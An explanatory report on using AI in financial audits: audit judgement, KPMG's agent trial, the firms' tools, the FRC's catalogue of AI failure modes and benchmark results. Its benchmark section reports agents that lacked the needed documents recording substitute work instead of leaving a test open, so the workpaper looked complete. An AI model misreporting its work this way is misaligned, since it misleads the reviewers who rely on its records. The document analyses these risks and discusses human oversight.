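# AI in place of human judgement in auditing: the risks and how human oversight is meant to work

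## What does an auditor decide, and what would it mean to leave that to a machine?

A financial statement audit is an independent examination of a company's accounts that ends in a signed opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement. The company's managers write the accounts, and the shareholders, lenders and suppliers who read them usually can't check them. The audit gives these readers a better reason to trust the accounts than management's word. The company usually hires the auditor, but the auditor acts for the people who use the accounts and for the wider public, according to *What is an audit?* (2025), an explainer from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK.

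An error or fraud is material if it is large or important enough to influence the people who rely on the accounts, so even a small fraud can be material. The auditor aims for reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material error or fraud. Absolute assurance is impossible because most audit evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive", according to the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200 (Revised June 2016)* (2022). In AICPA & CIMA's *What does an auditor do?* (2025), Ahava Goldman, who works on auditing standards at the main American accountancy body, describes the accounts as "right enough that it won't make a difference in your decision" about lending the company money.

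Internal audit is a different job, in which a company's own employees test its controls and procedures so that it can improve them.

Audit firms have used software for decades, but AI can now produce something resembling the auditor's judgement, such as a statement, with reasons, that a customer will pay its debt.

### Who the bodies are

Accountants belong to professional bodies, which examine them and hold them to a code of conduct. The most relevant here are the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), its Scottish counterpart ICAS, and the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has members worldwide.

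The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes an ethics code, which requires auditors to be independent of the companies they audit. Many countries adopt or adapt these rules.

Regulators can enforce auditing standards. The FRC issues the UK version of the international standards and monitors how well firms follow it. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that carry them out. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) brings national regulators together. Several of these bodies have issued guidance on AI since 2025.

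### One audit, stage by stage

An exam question for trainee accountants, reproduced on the tuition forum OpenTuition, describes a company called Encore Co. Its customers owe it $9.1 million at the year end, up from $7.1 million a year earlier, and they now take 66 days on average to pay, up from 49. The credit controller, whose job is to chase them, left in January, and the company has only recently found a replacement. Encore has set aside an allowance of $182,000 for debts it expects never to collect. That is 2% of the total, the same share as the year before, which looks odd when customers are taking longer to pay.

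The first steps in the Office of the Auditor General of British Columbia's *Financial audit process* come before the audit proper. They are a check on the auditor's own independence and a letter that sets out what the auditor and management each have to do.

Then the auditors assess risk. They learn how the business works, question its staff and look for the places where a misstatement is most likely. At Encore, somebody has to judge whether the late payments make the customer balance risky. The extra 17 days might mean that one big customer negotiated longer terms, or equally that nobody chased late payments for several months.

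In planning, the auditor turns those risks into a programme of work and judges how much error to accept. Auditors set a figure for materiality and, for each account, a tolerable misstatement, which is the largest error that account could contain without making the financial statements as a whole materially wrong. They also choose which debts to examine one by one and which to sample. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on sampling, an auditor should individually examine any item where the risk of relying on a sample is not justified, such as one whose misstatement could by itself exceed the tolerable amount.

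The auditor next gathers audit evidence, the information on which they base a conclusion. In the examiner's model answer for Encore, the auditor lists the debts by age, checks whether old ones have produced any cash since the year end, reads the correspondence for disputes and asks the credit controller which customers are likely to pay. Cash in the bank settles most doubts, and is much stronger evidence than the opinion of a credit controller who has just arrived. The auditor has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and the FRC warns that more of it may not make up for poor quality.

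Evaluating the evidence starts with arithmetic. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor tests 50 of 1,000 invoices and finds that they overstate sales by $3,000 in total. The sample is a twentieth of the invoices, so the auditor projects an overstatement of $60,000 and compares it with the tolerable misstatement. A projection far below that limit is reassuring, but if it is close, the true overstatement could easily exceed the limit, and no rule sets how close is too close.

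After checking the figures, an auditor has to decide whether to believe management's explanations of them. The FRC's *Professional Judgement Guidance Illustrative examples* (2022) gives the invented case of F plc, a manufacturer that reports net debt (borrowings minus cash) of £8 million at the year end, though the figure was around £24 million for most of the year. Shortly before the year end, the company delayed paying its suppliers and offered customers discounts for paying early, and its cash rose from about £9 million to £25 million. The audit team tested every balance involved and found nothing wrong. Management argues that it acted for normal commercial reasons, that the £8 million is correct, and that a reader could see the effects elsewhere in the accounts. The engagement partner, who is responsible for the audit and its report (in the UK, the Responsible Individual), considers each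 claim in turn. She has doubts about the motive, and she recognises that a correct figure can still mislead. She gives some weight to the point about the rest of the accounts but thinks few readers would make the connection. The FRC leaves her final decision open.

She shows professional scepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind, being alert to signs of error or fraud, and assessing evidence critically. The planned tests had all found nothing wrong, and the problem surfaced because a member of her team thought the jump in cash was strange.

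The last stage is the opinion. In another example from the same FRC document, a partner must decide whether an events company's accounts should disclose serious doubt about its survival. The company cannot repay a loan that will soon fall due. Its bank has agreed to renew the loan, but only informally, and an expert the partner brought in reports that lenders are becoming less willing to lend to the sector. The shareholders have written a supportive letter but refuse to sign anything binding. Last year's partner saw no material uncertainty, and management, with the deadline close, presses the new partner to say the same. She is satisfied that the company can prepare its accounts on the basis that it will go on trading. She is much less convinced that there is no uncertainty to disclose, and she cannot settle that question by calculation.

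The standards call all of this professional judgement, which means using training, knowledge and experience to decide what to do and what to conclude in the circumstances. In 2022 the FRC reported that the most significant quality problems its inspectors had found over several years involved poor judgement by auditors.

### The audit risk formula

Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. (The opposite mistake, condemning sound accounts, falls outside the term.) Auditors often break it into parts:

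audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines each part. Inherent risk is how prone an item is to material misstatement, leaving aside the company's own checks. Control risk is the risk that those checks will neither prevent the misstatement nor catch it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss it too. The parts multiply because a bad figure reaches the reader only if a misstatement arises, gets past the company and then gets past the auditor.

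The first two belong to the company, and the auditor can only assess them. Detection risk is the one the auditor controls, by doing more work or better work. So in practice auditors run the formula backwards. Say the auditor wants audit risk on Encore's customer balance to be no more than 5%, puts inherent risk at the maximum of 100%, and thinks the company's controls would catch a material misstatement about half the time, which makes control risk 50%. Then:

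detection risk = 5% ÷ (100% × 50%) = 10%

The auditor's combined procedures can have at most a 10% chance of missing a material misstatement. If the controls were worthless, control risk would be 100% and that limit would fall to 5%, so the auditor would need larger samples or stronger tests. The PCAOB also shows how to divide the 10% between procedures. If a comparison of this year's figures with expected figures has a 30% chance of missing the misstatement, the test of individual invoices can have a 33% chance of missing it, since 30% of 33% is about 10%.

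In the Encore case, the auditor used judgement to choose the 5% and to assess the 100% and the 50%. The 10% is calculated from those three numbers, so it is only as reliable as they are. If Encore's controls catch nothing, an auditor who planned for detection risk of 10% faces an audit risk of 10%, double the target, and the calculation would not reveal it. The PCAOB describes the model as an aid to planning that leaves out some of the relevant factors. The FRC goes further and holds that nobody can define the acceptable level of risk in numbers.

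Some detection risk remains even when the auditor tests everything. An auditor can examine every invoice and still fail to recognise a false one, or can use a test that cannot find the problem. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts in the ledger will not reveal debts that the company left out. This matters for AI because one of its main attractions is that it can read every document, where a human team could only read a sample.

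### Rules, predictions, language models and agents

The oldest audit software follows rules that a person wrote. A script that lists every Encore invoice more than 90 days overdue will produce the same list each time, and anyone who reads the rule knows what will be on it. Predictive machine learning works from patterns in past data, and might estimate how likely each customer is to default.

Generative AI produces content in response to a prompt. In auditing this nearly always means a large language model, a system that has learned statistical patterns from very large amounts of text. It could read Encore's correspondence with a customer and draft a note on whether the two are in dispute. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) defines an agentic system as one that pursues a goal across several steps without a person instructing it at each one, possibly with some freedom to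 choose how. If asked whether Encore's allowance is adequate, such a system might pull the ledger, match old invoices to later bank receipts, search the correspondence for complaints, decide that two customers need a closer look and write up a conclusion. A language model usually directs the work and does part of it, while rule-based and predictive components handle tasks such as doing calculations and flagging anomalies.

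The international standards call the whole range "automated tools and techniques", a term the IAASB deliberately kept broad to cover future technologies. The IAASB's *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2026) proposes defining or replacing the term.

The FRC uses "human in the loop" to mean a person who directs, authorises or reviews a system's actions or outputs while it is in use. That person writes each prompt and reads each answer when using a simple generative tool, but may be involved in an agentic system's work only at control points, which are defined moments to review the work so far, authorise the next step or redirect the work.

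### Four degrees of delegation

How much of a judgement the auditor hands over is a separate question from what kind of software they use. Suppose one of Encore's customers owes $400,000 and is five months late, and the auditor has to judge whether it will pay. A tool could have any of four roles in that judgement.

1. The tool assists. It collects the invoice, the bank receipts since the year end and the emails. The auditor reads them and decides.
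2. The tool recommends. It also offers a view, say that the debt is good because a part payment has come in. The auditor weighs the evidence and reaches a conclusion, which may be a different one.
3. The tool decides and a person reviews. It classes the debt as collectable and enters that in the audit file. An auditor examines the entry and can overturn it, but if she does nothing it stands.
4. The tool decides and nobody reviews. It classes the debt as collectable, the team does no more work on it, and no one ever looks at the classification.

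The fourth is an unsupervised automated decision, meaning a machine's conclusion that shapes the audit without anyone having examined it. The definition does not require AI, since a script that drops every invoice under $500 from testing also meets it. But a person chose the script's rule and could foresee each result, whereas nobody can tell in advance what a language model will conclude from a particular customer's emails.

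Two worked examples in the FRC's guidance, both about a hypothetical firm, sit near opposite ends of this scale. In the first, a language model summarises the minutes of board meetings and points to the passages most likely to matter. The firm still requires the auditor to read the minutes, so the tool assists the auditor. In the second, a tool reads a company's sales contracts and gives each one a risk score based on features that make revenue easy to misstate, such as refunds or contingent payments. The auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold. By default, nobody checks the individual scores.

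When the tool scores a contract below the threshold, it has in effect decided that this procedure will not examine the contract further, and no human has reviewed that decision. As safeguards, the firm in the example tests the tool before releasing it, has the tool pass doubtful cases to a person, and has the audit team consider whether the overall result fits what it knows of the company. Other procedures may also cover the same revenue. The FRC presents this as one possible design, perhaps not the best, but it clearly does not consider every unreviewed machine decision unacceptable.

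Auditors have always left most contracts unread, but in ordinary audit sampling every contract has some chance of selection, which is why the auditor can project the results onto the rest. A contract that the tool misreads as safe has no chance of selection, and if the tool consistently misreads one kind of clause, every contract containing it may be left out. An auditor who picks out the risky contracts by hand can make the same mistake, but a colleague can ask her why she chose as she did.

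How much an auditor delegates can also change while the software stays the same. The FRC describes the risk that an auditor treats an AI risk assessment as the conclusion because she does not understand that it was meant to inform her judgement. If the tool rates Encore's customer balance as low risk and she plans the audit on that basis without examining why, the tool has made a decision without supervision, although the firm built it only to make recommendations.

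## How much of an audit does AI carry out today?

At the largest firms, AI now does many of the tasks in an audit and drafts some of the findings, while people review its work and sign the opinion. It is hard to be more exact because Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC (the Big Four) describe what their tools do but give few figures on how much of an audit the tools carry out or how often auditors overrule the results. The fullest public example is a trial in which KPMG's UK firm had AI agents work through an entire audit.

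### Project Exponential

KPMG ran the trial, called Project Exponential, earlier in 2026 on an unnamed client in the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized companies listed in London. A human team audited the same company in the usual way at the same time. KPMG used only the human team's audit, not the agents' work, to sign off the accounts, according to the Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*, which summarises a *Financial Times* story.

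Umesh (2026), in *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company*, reported that auditors had used AI for individual tasks before, but not throughout a major UK audit. Building the system took KPMG four months. The people who built and ran it ranged from junior accountants to two partners, and it used more than 100 agents across every phase of the audit. (Ingham (2026), in *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans in FTSE 250*, puts the number at "dozens". The count is a poor guide to how much the AI did in any case, since one agent might perform a whole test and another a single step of it.)

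The agents gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings. At a company like Encore, whose customers had started paying late, the agents might list the debts by age, match them to later bank receipts, write up the test, suggest which customers to ask about, and draft a finding on whether the allowance for bad debts is large enough.

Kobie (2026), in *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*, reports that people told the agents what to achieve, gave them information about the company and from previous audits, reviewed the work throughout, challenged the conclusions and signed off on the results. Cath Burnet, KPMG UK's head of audit, said the team had a different "shape and size" from a conventional one, but she called human involvement "critical".

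Burnet concluded that the AI audit matched the normal audit in most cases. She said that in several areas the agents went deeper than the accountants and asked better questions, partly because they could get through large datasets much faster than people.

In at least one case, an auditor had to step in after an agent failed to match regulations with the company's documents. Checking that a company has done or disclosed what a rule requires can be difficult, even if it sounds routine, because companies rarely describe their affairs in the words of the rule. How such a failure is discovered matters as much as how often it happens. A person knows to take over if the agent reports that it can't find a match, but if it reports a match that isn't there, nobody will know unless someone opens the documents.

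Burnet said the system logs every interaction down to the character, with the time. A reviewer can use such a log to trace a conclusion back to its evidence. But the log of 100 agents working through a whole audit is probably far too long for anyone to read in full, so it will mostly help a reviewer who already suspects something.

KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits before it considers wider use with clients. Burnet said the technology could not yet handle thousands of audits, and that few companies have data clean enough to deploy AI on a large scale. She doesn't expect AI to ever run an audit, and she said the trial had strengthened her view that auditors need to know the business and apply their own judgement.

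### How much the comparison proves

The trial covered one client. KPMG made the comparison itself and has published no error rates. That leaves Burnet's statement that the two audits mostly agreed, which does not show that the agents were accurate. If the accounts contained no material misstatement and the human team rightly found none, a program that passed every balance without looking at it would have reached almost all the same conclusions. The trial could test whether the agents can catch a material misstatement only if the accounts contained one.

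Twenty more audits may not settle this either. If one company in 20 gave its auditor materially misstated accounts (an invented figure), there would be about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of the 20 companies in the larger trial had done so. If just one had, the agents would have only one set of misstated accounts to catch. KPMG would learn more by planting known errors in a copy of a ledger, then counting how many the agents and a human team each found and how many correct entries each wrongly queried.

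The two audits also weren't independent of each other. The agents had information from previous audits, and last year's file can show which risks the human auditors worried about and what they decided. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the previous year's human judgements. This makes the comparison a poor test of whether agents could have reached those judgements without people, though it isn't unfair, since human auditors read last year's file too.

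Burnet's claim about better questions deserves some weight because she runs the audit practice and was comparing the agents with her own staff. But a question helps readers of the accounts only if the answer changes something, such as a figure, a disclosure or the auditor's next test.

The choice of client may also have affected the trial's result. If few companies have clean enough data, the company in the trial was presumably one of those few, and a company with tidy records probably has better controls too. Agents may do worse on a company with messy records, which is also where an auditor would expect more misstatements.

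Finally, KPMG has a commercial interest in AI auditing. It launched its newest AI audit platform in the United States the same week the press reported the trial. That is a reason to want figures from outside the firm, though Burnet was open about the agents' failure and how far the system is from general use.

### The tools auditors already use

Project Exponential was an experiment, but the big firms have also put agents into the software that their auditors use on real engagements. Alkan (2026) wrote in *Audit's not-so-secret agents*, an article in ACCA's magazine, that "this is no longer a pilot phase." That is compatible with KPMG's caution, because the firms use these agents for particular tasks. KPMG, at least, is still testing an audit in which agents do nearly everything in sequence.

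EY's auditors use a platform called EY Canvas for about 160,000 audits a year. *EY Rolls Out Agentic AI in Assurance Across Its Global Network* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that EY announced in April 2026 that it was building a system of AI agents into the platform. Alkan's list of what the agents can do now is fairly modest. They help to assign tasks, raise review notes (comments on a colleague's work that must be resolved), start requests to the client, and answer questions about the engagement, citing their sources. Later in 2026, EY planned to add agents that gather evidence and others that work on workpapers, the auditor's record of each test. It expects agents to support every stage of the audit by 2028.

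Most of what EY's agents do today is assistance, on the scale of delegation set out earlier. An auditor who asks an agent a question can open the source and decide for herself. A review note is closer to a recommendation, as it points to a possible problem and leaves the response to a person. The workpaper agents could go further, because if an agent drafts the record of a test, including the result, and the draft stands unless the auditor changes it, the tool decides and a person reviews.

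In April 2025, KPMG announced that it was adding agents to its platform, Clara, for tasks including substantive procedures, which test the figures themselves, and that more than 95,000 auditors would have them (KPMG, 2025). The same announcement described a tool that helps auditors complete disclosure checklists, which list what a set of accounts has to reveal. That seems close to the task at which an agent later failed in Project Exponential, but with a checklist the auditor has a defined list of items and can check each answer.

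KPMG Clara intelligence, the version that KPMG launched in the US in November 2026, delegates more of the work to AI agents. According to KPMG (2026), auditors "direct and review" workflows that agents orchestrate. The auditor acts at the start and then at the end or at control points along the way, and the agents carry out the steps in between. KPMG's slogan is "AI-enabled, human assured", and EY's is "human-led, agent-operated". Both slogans emphasise people, but they mostly describe the third degree of delegation, in which a machine reaches a result and a person can overturn it.

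Andy Hammond, PwC's global assurance leader, told the *Financial Times* that PwC had also run AI through the full audit process alongside conventional audits. The firm has said that an integrated AI process covering the whole audit will be ready for calendar 2026 audits. Many of the opinions on those audits will come in early 2027, so there is little to judge yet. Deloitte launched an agent platform, Zora, in 2025. Its Dutch firm has rolled out a tool called Headstart, which it wants to support virtually all of its legally required audits.

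The table places the better-documented tools on the scale. The placements are inferences from the firms' descriptions, and an audit team may rely on a tool more or less heavily than its firm intends.

| Tool | What the AI does | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| EY Canvas agents in use now | Help assign tasks, raise review notes, start client requests, answer questions with sources | Assists, and sometimes recommends |
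| EY agents planned for late 2026 | Gather evidence and work on workpapers | Assists with evidence; decides with review if a drafted result stands by default |
| KPMG Clara intelligence | Carries out sequences of tasks that auditors direct and review | Mostly decides with review |
| KPMG's Project Exponential | Worked through every phase and drafted findings | Recommended or decided with review, but had no effect on the signed audit |
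| PwC's parallel trials | Ran the full audit process beside a conventional audit | Unclear |

### Testing everything

No firm advertises a tool of the fourth degree, in which the machine decides and nobody reviews the decision. But the feature that firms promote most heavily, analysing entire populations of data instead of samples, comes close to requiring one. Sebastian Stöckle, who leads innovation and AI for audit at KPMG International, told Alkan that the firm is moving towards this kind of analysis. Burnet compares sampling to dipping a fishing net into a river, and the new method to stretching a net across it.

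EY's platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year, the individual records that make up a company's books. That is an average of almost nine million lines for each of 160,000 audits. A person who spent 30 seconds on every line would need more than 35 years of full-time work to finish one audit. So software has to sort through all the lines, and people examine the few it picks out. Which lines it picks depends on how its criteria are set. If it picks one in 10,000, the team has about 875 to look at, and millions pass because the software found nothing odd about them.

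Sorting entries with a tool isn't necessarily worse than sampling them, and much of the sorting may follow fixed rules that a person wrote. Passing an entry is also usually a trivial decision compared with judging whether a company will survive. But the auditor no longer has a random sample to project from, so she needs to know how often the tool passes entries it should have flagged. KPMG did not publish that kind of error rate for its trial.

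EY tests and certifies its AI capabilities before release and monitors them afterwards, including for drift, a gradual change in how a model behaves. These checks offer some protection, and they cover the tool as a whole rather than individual decisions. Marc Welters, chair of Norea, the Dutch professional body for IT auditors, supports this wider view. He argues that as agents become more autonomous, checking whether individual outputs are reliable is no longer enough, and firms must also ask whether people have sufficient control over the whole process.

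### What regulators and other firms report

Audit regulators can see the work of more than one firm, so their view is a useful check on the firms' own publicity. In 2026, IFIAR, whose members regulate auditors in 56 jurisdictions, published a report on technology in audits. Firms are increasingly building data analytics, AI and automation into their audit work, according to a summary in the South African Accounting Academy's *IFIAR* (2026). Examples include carrying out audits more consistently, assessing risk with predictive analytics or real-time data, and identifying unusual or unauthorised transactions.

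The last two concern where to look. An auditor still has to find out whether an unusual payment is fraudulent, so the tool seems only to recommend, but the payments it passes over may get no further attention. The regulators think this use of tools could improve quality when people lead the work. The risks they name include weak oversight and auditors who rely on a tool's output and challenge it too little.

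The regulators' report is decent evidence that these uses exist in practice and that regulators worry about over-reliance, but it can't support an estimate of how many audits depend on AI. In announcing the report, IFIAR (2026) explained that the observations come from information shared with IFIAR and are not a comprehensive assessment of the technology or of how well it works across firms and countries.

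Surveys give only a rough measure of how much auditors use AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Audit firms embed AI while tightening validation controls* (2026) reports that the research company IDC surveyed more than 1,000 audit and accounting professionals worldwide, and 66% said their firm had made AI part of its strategy, used it widely in some areas of work or was running pilots. That figure includes both firms that use AI every day and firms that have only mentioned it in a strategy document. Some respondents may never work on an audit, and the survey's sponsor, Caseware, sells software to the profession. The survey suggests little more than that interest in AI extends well beyond the Big Four. Alkan's figure that around 60% of German audit firms have an AI competence centre has a similar weakness, since a firm can set up a centre long before its audit teams change how they work.

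Fees might have offered an indirect way to estimate how much of an audit AI carries out, because firms have traditionally charged by the hour. If agents were doing a large share of the work, clients could expect smaller bills. KPMG acknowledged that AI could save time but declined to say whether it would lower fees. Paul Goodhew, who leads assurance innovation at EY, expects prices to depend less on hours and more on factors such as risk, complexity and technology. If he is right, outsiders will find it harder to tell from an audit bill how much of the work people did.

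## How can an AI tool reach a wrong audit conclusion?

In its March 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI, written for the technical teams that build audit firms' tools, the FRC identifies three kinds of risk to audit quality. The tool's output may be deficient, or an auditor may misuse sound output. The firm's methodology, its internal rules for how teams audit, may also permit an approach that fails to meet auditing standards even when the tool works and everyone follows the instructions. A better model helps only with the first risk, because the other two can arise even when the output is correct.

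### Five ways an output can be deficient

The FRC lists hallucination, omission, distortion, faulty reasoning and inconsistency as ways an AI tool can go wrong. Any of these could affect the answer if Encore's auditor asks a language model whether the customer who owes $400,000 and is five months late will pay.

A hallucination is information that the model has made up, such as a $150,000 payment in February that doesn't appear on any bank statement. Looking for the payment would reveal the mistake at once, but an auditor who doesn't look may well treat the debt as collectible.

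An omission leaves out something the answer should include, such as an email from the customer complaining about faulty goods. Omissions are harder to catch because the answer contains nothing for the auditor to look up. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the files of invented companies and had auditors go through some of the resulting workpapers. In one case, an agent opened a schedule of shipments around the year end, which auditors use to check that sales are recorded in the right year. The schedule lacked details the agent needed, and the agent concluded that they were not available, though the full shipping log contained them.

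Distortion changes the meaning or emphasis of real information. If the customer wrote "we will pay once you replace the faulty units" and the model reports that the customer intends to pay, the report is based on the email but misleads the auditor by leaving out the condition.

Faulty reasoning means the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. Agents in the same experiment checked customers' debts against a report of cash receipts that the client had prepared, when they should have used the bank statement. The figures may well have agreed, but that would show only that the client's records match each other. Other agents had to examine events after the year end but had no documents from that period. They documented work on the current year's transactions instead of leaving the item open. A reader who skims such a workpaper could easily think somebody had done the test.

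An output is inconsistent if it contradicts itself, or contradicts an earlier output without a good reason. The model might classify the $400,000 debt as doubtful in one memo and sound in another, on the same evidence. Huang and colleagues describe agents that added figures to a table but failed to exclude them from the column total.

The FRC attributes these faults to language models reproducing statistical patterns without true understanding, depending on their training data, and being able to take in only a limited amount of text at once (the context window). Whether models understand anything is disputed, but auditors don't need to settle that question, because a fluent answer can be wrong either way.

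People can also cause a deficient output by giving the tool the wrong instructions. In an example from the FRC, an auditor asks a tool to compare each of a company's controls with a set of criteria and then combine the results into an overall view. The auditor does not ask it to look for weaknesses that the controls share, so the overall view may be too favourable.

Suppose Encore has three checks on payments to suppliers, and each one compares the payment with a list of approved suppliers. If each check misses one false payment in five, and they fail independently, fewer than one false payment in 100 gets past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%). But if an employee can add a false supplier to the list, payments to that supplier get past all three checks every time. The tool correctly rates each check as well designed, and the auditor concludes that control risk is low. She then uses that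 assessment in the audit risk formula to work out how much testing is needed, and plans too little testing of payments.

### What agents add

An agentic system usually has an orchestrator, a language model that interprets the goal, plans the work, assigns tasks to other components and combines their results. Any of the five faults can occur in the orchestrator too, and the rest of the system then relies on the resulting error.

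One danger the FRC describes is that the system's goal can drift during a long job. The job produces more text than the context window can hold, so the system compresses the earlier text, and each compression can slightly change the meaning of the original instruction. Encore's auditor might ask whether the allowance for bad debts is still adequate now that customers are paying late. After several compressions, this could become "check that the allowance is 2% of receivables". The agents would correctly confirm that it is, without assessing whether 2% is still adequate.

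Small errors can also grow as they pass between components. Suppose one AI agent misses a mild complaint in a customer's email and records that there is no dispute. A second agent uses that record to lower the customer's risk rating, and a third picks fewer of the customer's invoices for testing because the rating is low. The first error has now reduced the testing that might have revealed it. Information can lose its meaning even when every component works correctly, for example when one agent summarises another's summary. Components can also define the same term differently. If one counts a debt as overdue from the invoice date and another from the payment due date, their lists will not match, even though each is correct by its own definition.

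When the orchestrator merges the results, it may invent a conclusion and attribute it to a component. For example, if an agent could open only half of Encore's correspondence and found no disputes in that half, the final memo might report that a review of the correspondence found no disputes. The FRC warns that a model may also word such conclusions too confidently. An auditor can catch the error by comparing the memo with the component's own output, but only if the system kept that output and she has a reason to check it.

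Adding an accurate component to an AI tool can make the tool worse at another part of its work. *FinBalance* (2026) tested models on turning a company's documents into accounting entries and a balance sheet, and on reporting any contradictions in the documents. When a ledger program gave the models accurate feedback on how far out their balance sheets were, the share of balance sheets that were exactly right rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying contradictions. Perhaps the models focused on making the balance sheet add up and paid less attention to whether the documents agreed. That is a bad trade for an auditor, because contradictory documents may be the first sign of fraud.

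### A sound output, misused

The FRC gives the example of a tool that correctly checks contracts for leases and summarises the relevant clauses. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts and does no other work on them. She therefore misses a clause that obliges the company to make a future payment, which may require a provision in the accounts.

Testing the tool's accuracy would not reveal this problem, because every lease summary was right. The mistake was about the scope of the answer. An auditor can make this mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other information, or because nobody told her what the tool covers.

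### Why testing everything can be weaker than it sounds

AI lets auditors run a procedure on every transaction, but the FRC points out that such a procedure may produce less conclusive evidence about each item. A firm's methodology can therefore also lead to a wrong conclusion if it treats the procedure as stronger evidence than a sample.

An auditor who samples 100 sales can trace each one to the customer's order, the delivery note and the bank. A tool that goes through a million sales may have only the ledger to work with, which means the amount, the date, the account and the person who made the entry. A false sale for an ordinary amount on an ordinary day looks fine. If the firm's methodology counts that sale as tested, it overstates the evidence. (The FRC does not insist that a new procedure be exactly as persuasive as the one it replaces, so long as the methodology doesn't exaggerate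 and the audit as a whole meets the standards.)

False alarms are another problem. In an invented example, a company has one million transactions, of which 100 are misstated. The tool flags 95% of the misstated transactions and 1% of the correct ones.

| | Misstated | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

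Only 95 of the 10,094 flags, or about one in 106, point to real misstatements. The tool is quite accurate, but misstatements are so rare that the 1% of correct transactions it wrongly flags far outnumber the 95% of misstated ones it catches. If 10,000 transactions were misstated instead of 100, nearly half the flags would be right.

The tool is still much better than a sample at finding rare errors. A random sample of 100 transactions would have about a 1% chance of including any of the 100 misstated ones. But auditors mostly use samples to find out whether errors are common enough to matter. If the auditor checks 100 randomly chosen transactions thoroughly and finds nothing wrong, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the transactions are misstated, without relying on an estimate of how accurate a tool is.

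The auditor's conclusion about the 989,906 unflagged transactions depends entirely on that estimate. Suppose the tool catches 95% of the errors in the firm's tests but only 20% of the errors at this company, because somebody there is committing a kind of fraud that the tests didn't include. The tool would then produce 10,019 flags instead of 10,094. Nobody would notice the difference, and the tool would have passed 80 misstated transactions.

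Someone also has to review the flags. At 15 minutes each, 10,094 flags would take one person more than 2,500 hours, well over a year's work. The firm could make the tool less sensitive, but it would then miss more problems. The firm could instead have a second machine clear the flags.

In theory, this works very well. If the second tool clears 99% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the real ones, about 190 flags remain for people to examine, and roughly 90 of them are real. Together, the two tools have missed about ten misstatements out of 100. The drawback is that the second tool has cleared about 9,900 flags without human review, and each of those is an automated decision about a transaction that the first tool had marked as suspicious.

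An auditor might check the second tool by examining 60 of the flags it cleared, but this is a weak test. Even if the tool had wrongly cleared half of the real misstatements, those misstatements would be so rare among the cleared flags that a random sample of 60 would include none of them about three times in four. Planting known errors would be a much better test, as it would for KPMG's agents.

The assumed false-alarm rate of 1% could also be far too low. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) took simplified accounts of 43 large American companies, inserted single errors into copies of them, and asked models whether each set was consistent. In nine of 14 complete runs, models reported errors in 95% to 100% of the unaltered accounts. This was partly because the prompt listed sums for the models to check, and the simplified accounts left out some of the items those sums needed. For example, Cisco's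 simplified accounts listed only cash, money owed by customers and inventory among its current assets. GPT-4.1 correctly added these up to $18.2 billion, then reported an error because the total given for current assets was $35.0 billion.

These are rates for whole sets of accounts, so they can't replace the 1% in the example. Panda also shows the same problem in a conventional program. When the program checked 15 accounting relationships, it raised no false alarms but found only about half the errors. With 30 relationships, it found every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts. One model, Claude Sonnet 4, found all the errors without a false alarm. However, its detection rate fell to 79% when the inserted figures were rounded as a real company would round them, because some errors had stood out only by their odd decimals.

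### How current models perform

Huang and colleagues published the closest test to real audit work in September 2026. Several of them work at Modus, an audit software company with an interest in the subject. The team built files for six synthetic companies, averaging 179 documents per company, and gave agents 45 workpapers to complete. Each workpaper had about ten scored checks, and an agent passed only if it met all of them.

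| Model | Workpapers passed | Checks met | Average cost | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 96% | $3.30 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 95% | $6.49 | 13 |
| Grok 4.6 | 47% | 91% | $1.62 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 89% | $0.91 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 91% | $2.96 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33% | 88% | $0.14 | 16 |

The two percentage columns differ mostly because each additional check is another chance to make a mistake. A model that gets each check right 96% of the time, independently, will get ten in a row right about two times in three. This is why the best model can be right about any one point nearly always and still make a mistake in about three in ten workpapers.

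That score is hard to judge without knowing what human auditors would have scored, and the comparison with them covers only time. The auditors on the project estimated that the same tasks would take them two to twelve hours, before any review. The marking is also strict, because one wrong check in ten fails the workpaper even if the error would never affect the audit opinion. But the agents had an easier job than real auditors. They received the audit plan, the assessed risks and templates listing the procedures to perform, and their files were tidier than many clients' records. The scored checks covered only part of each workpaper, so one that passed could still contain other errors. AI companies have since released newer models, which may well score higher.

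Huang and colleagues also tested AI as a reviewer by giving models completed workpapers and telling them to correct any mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the share of workpapers that passed from 29% to 62%, but more than a third still had errors. The models also made some workpapers worse.

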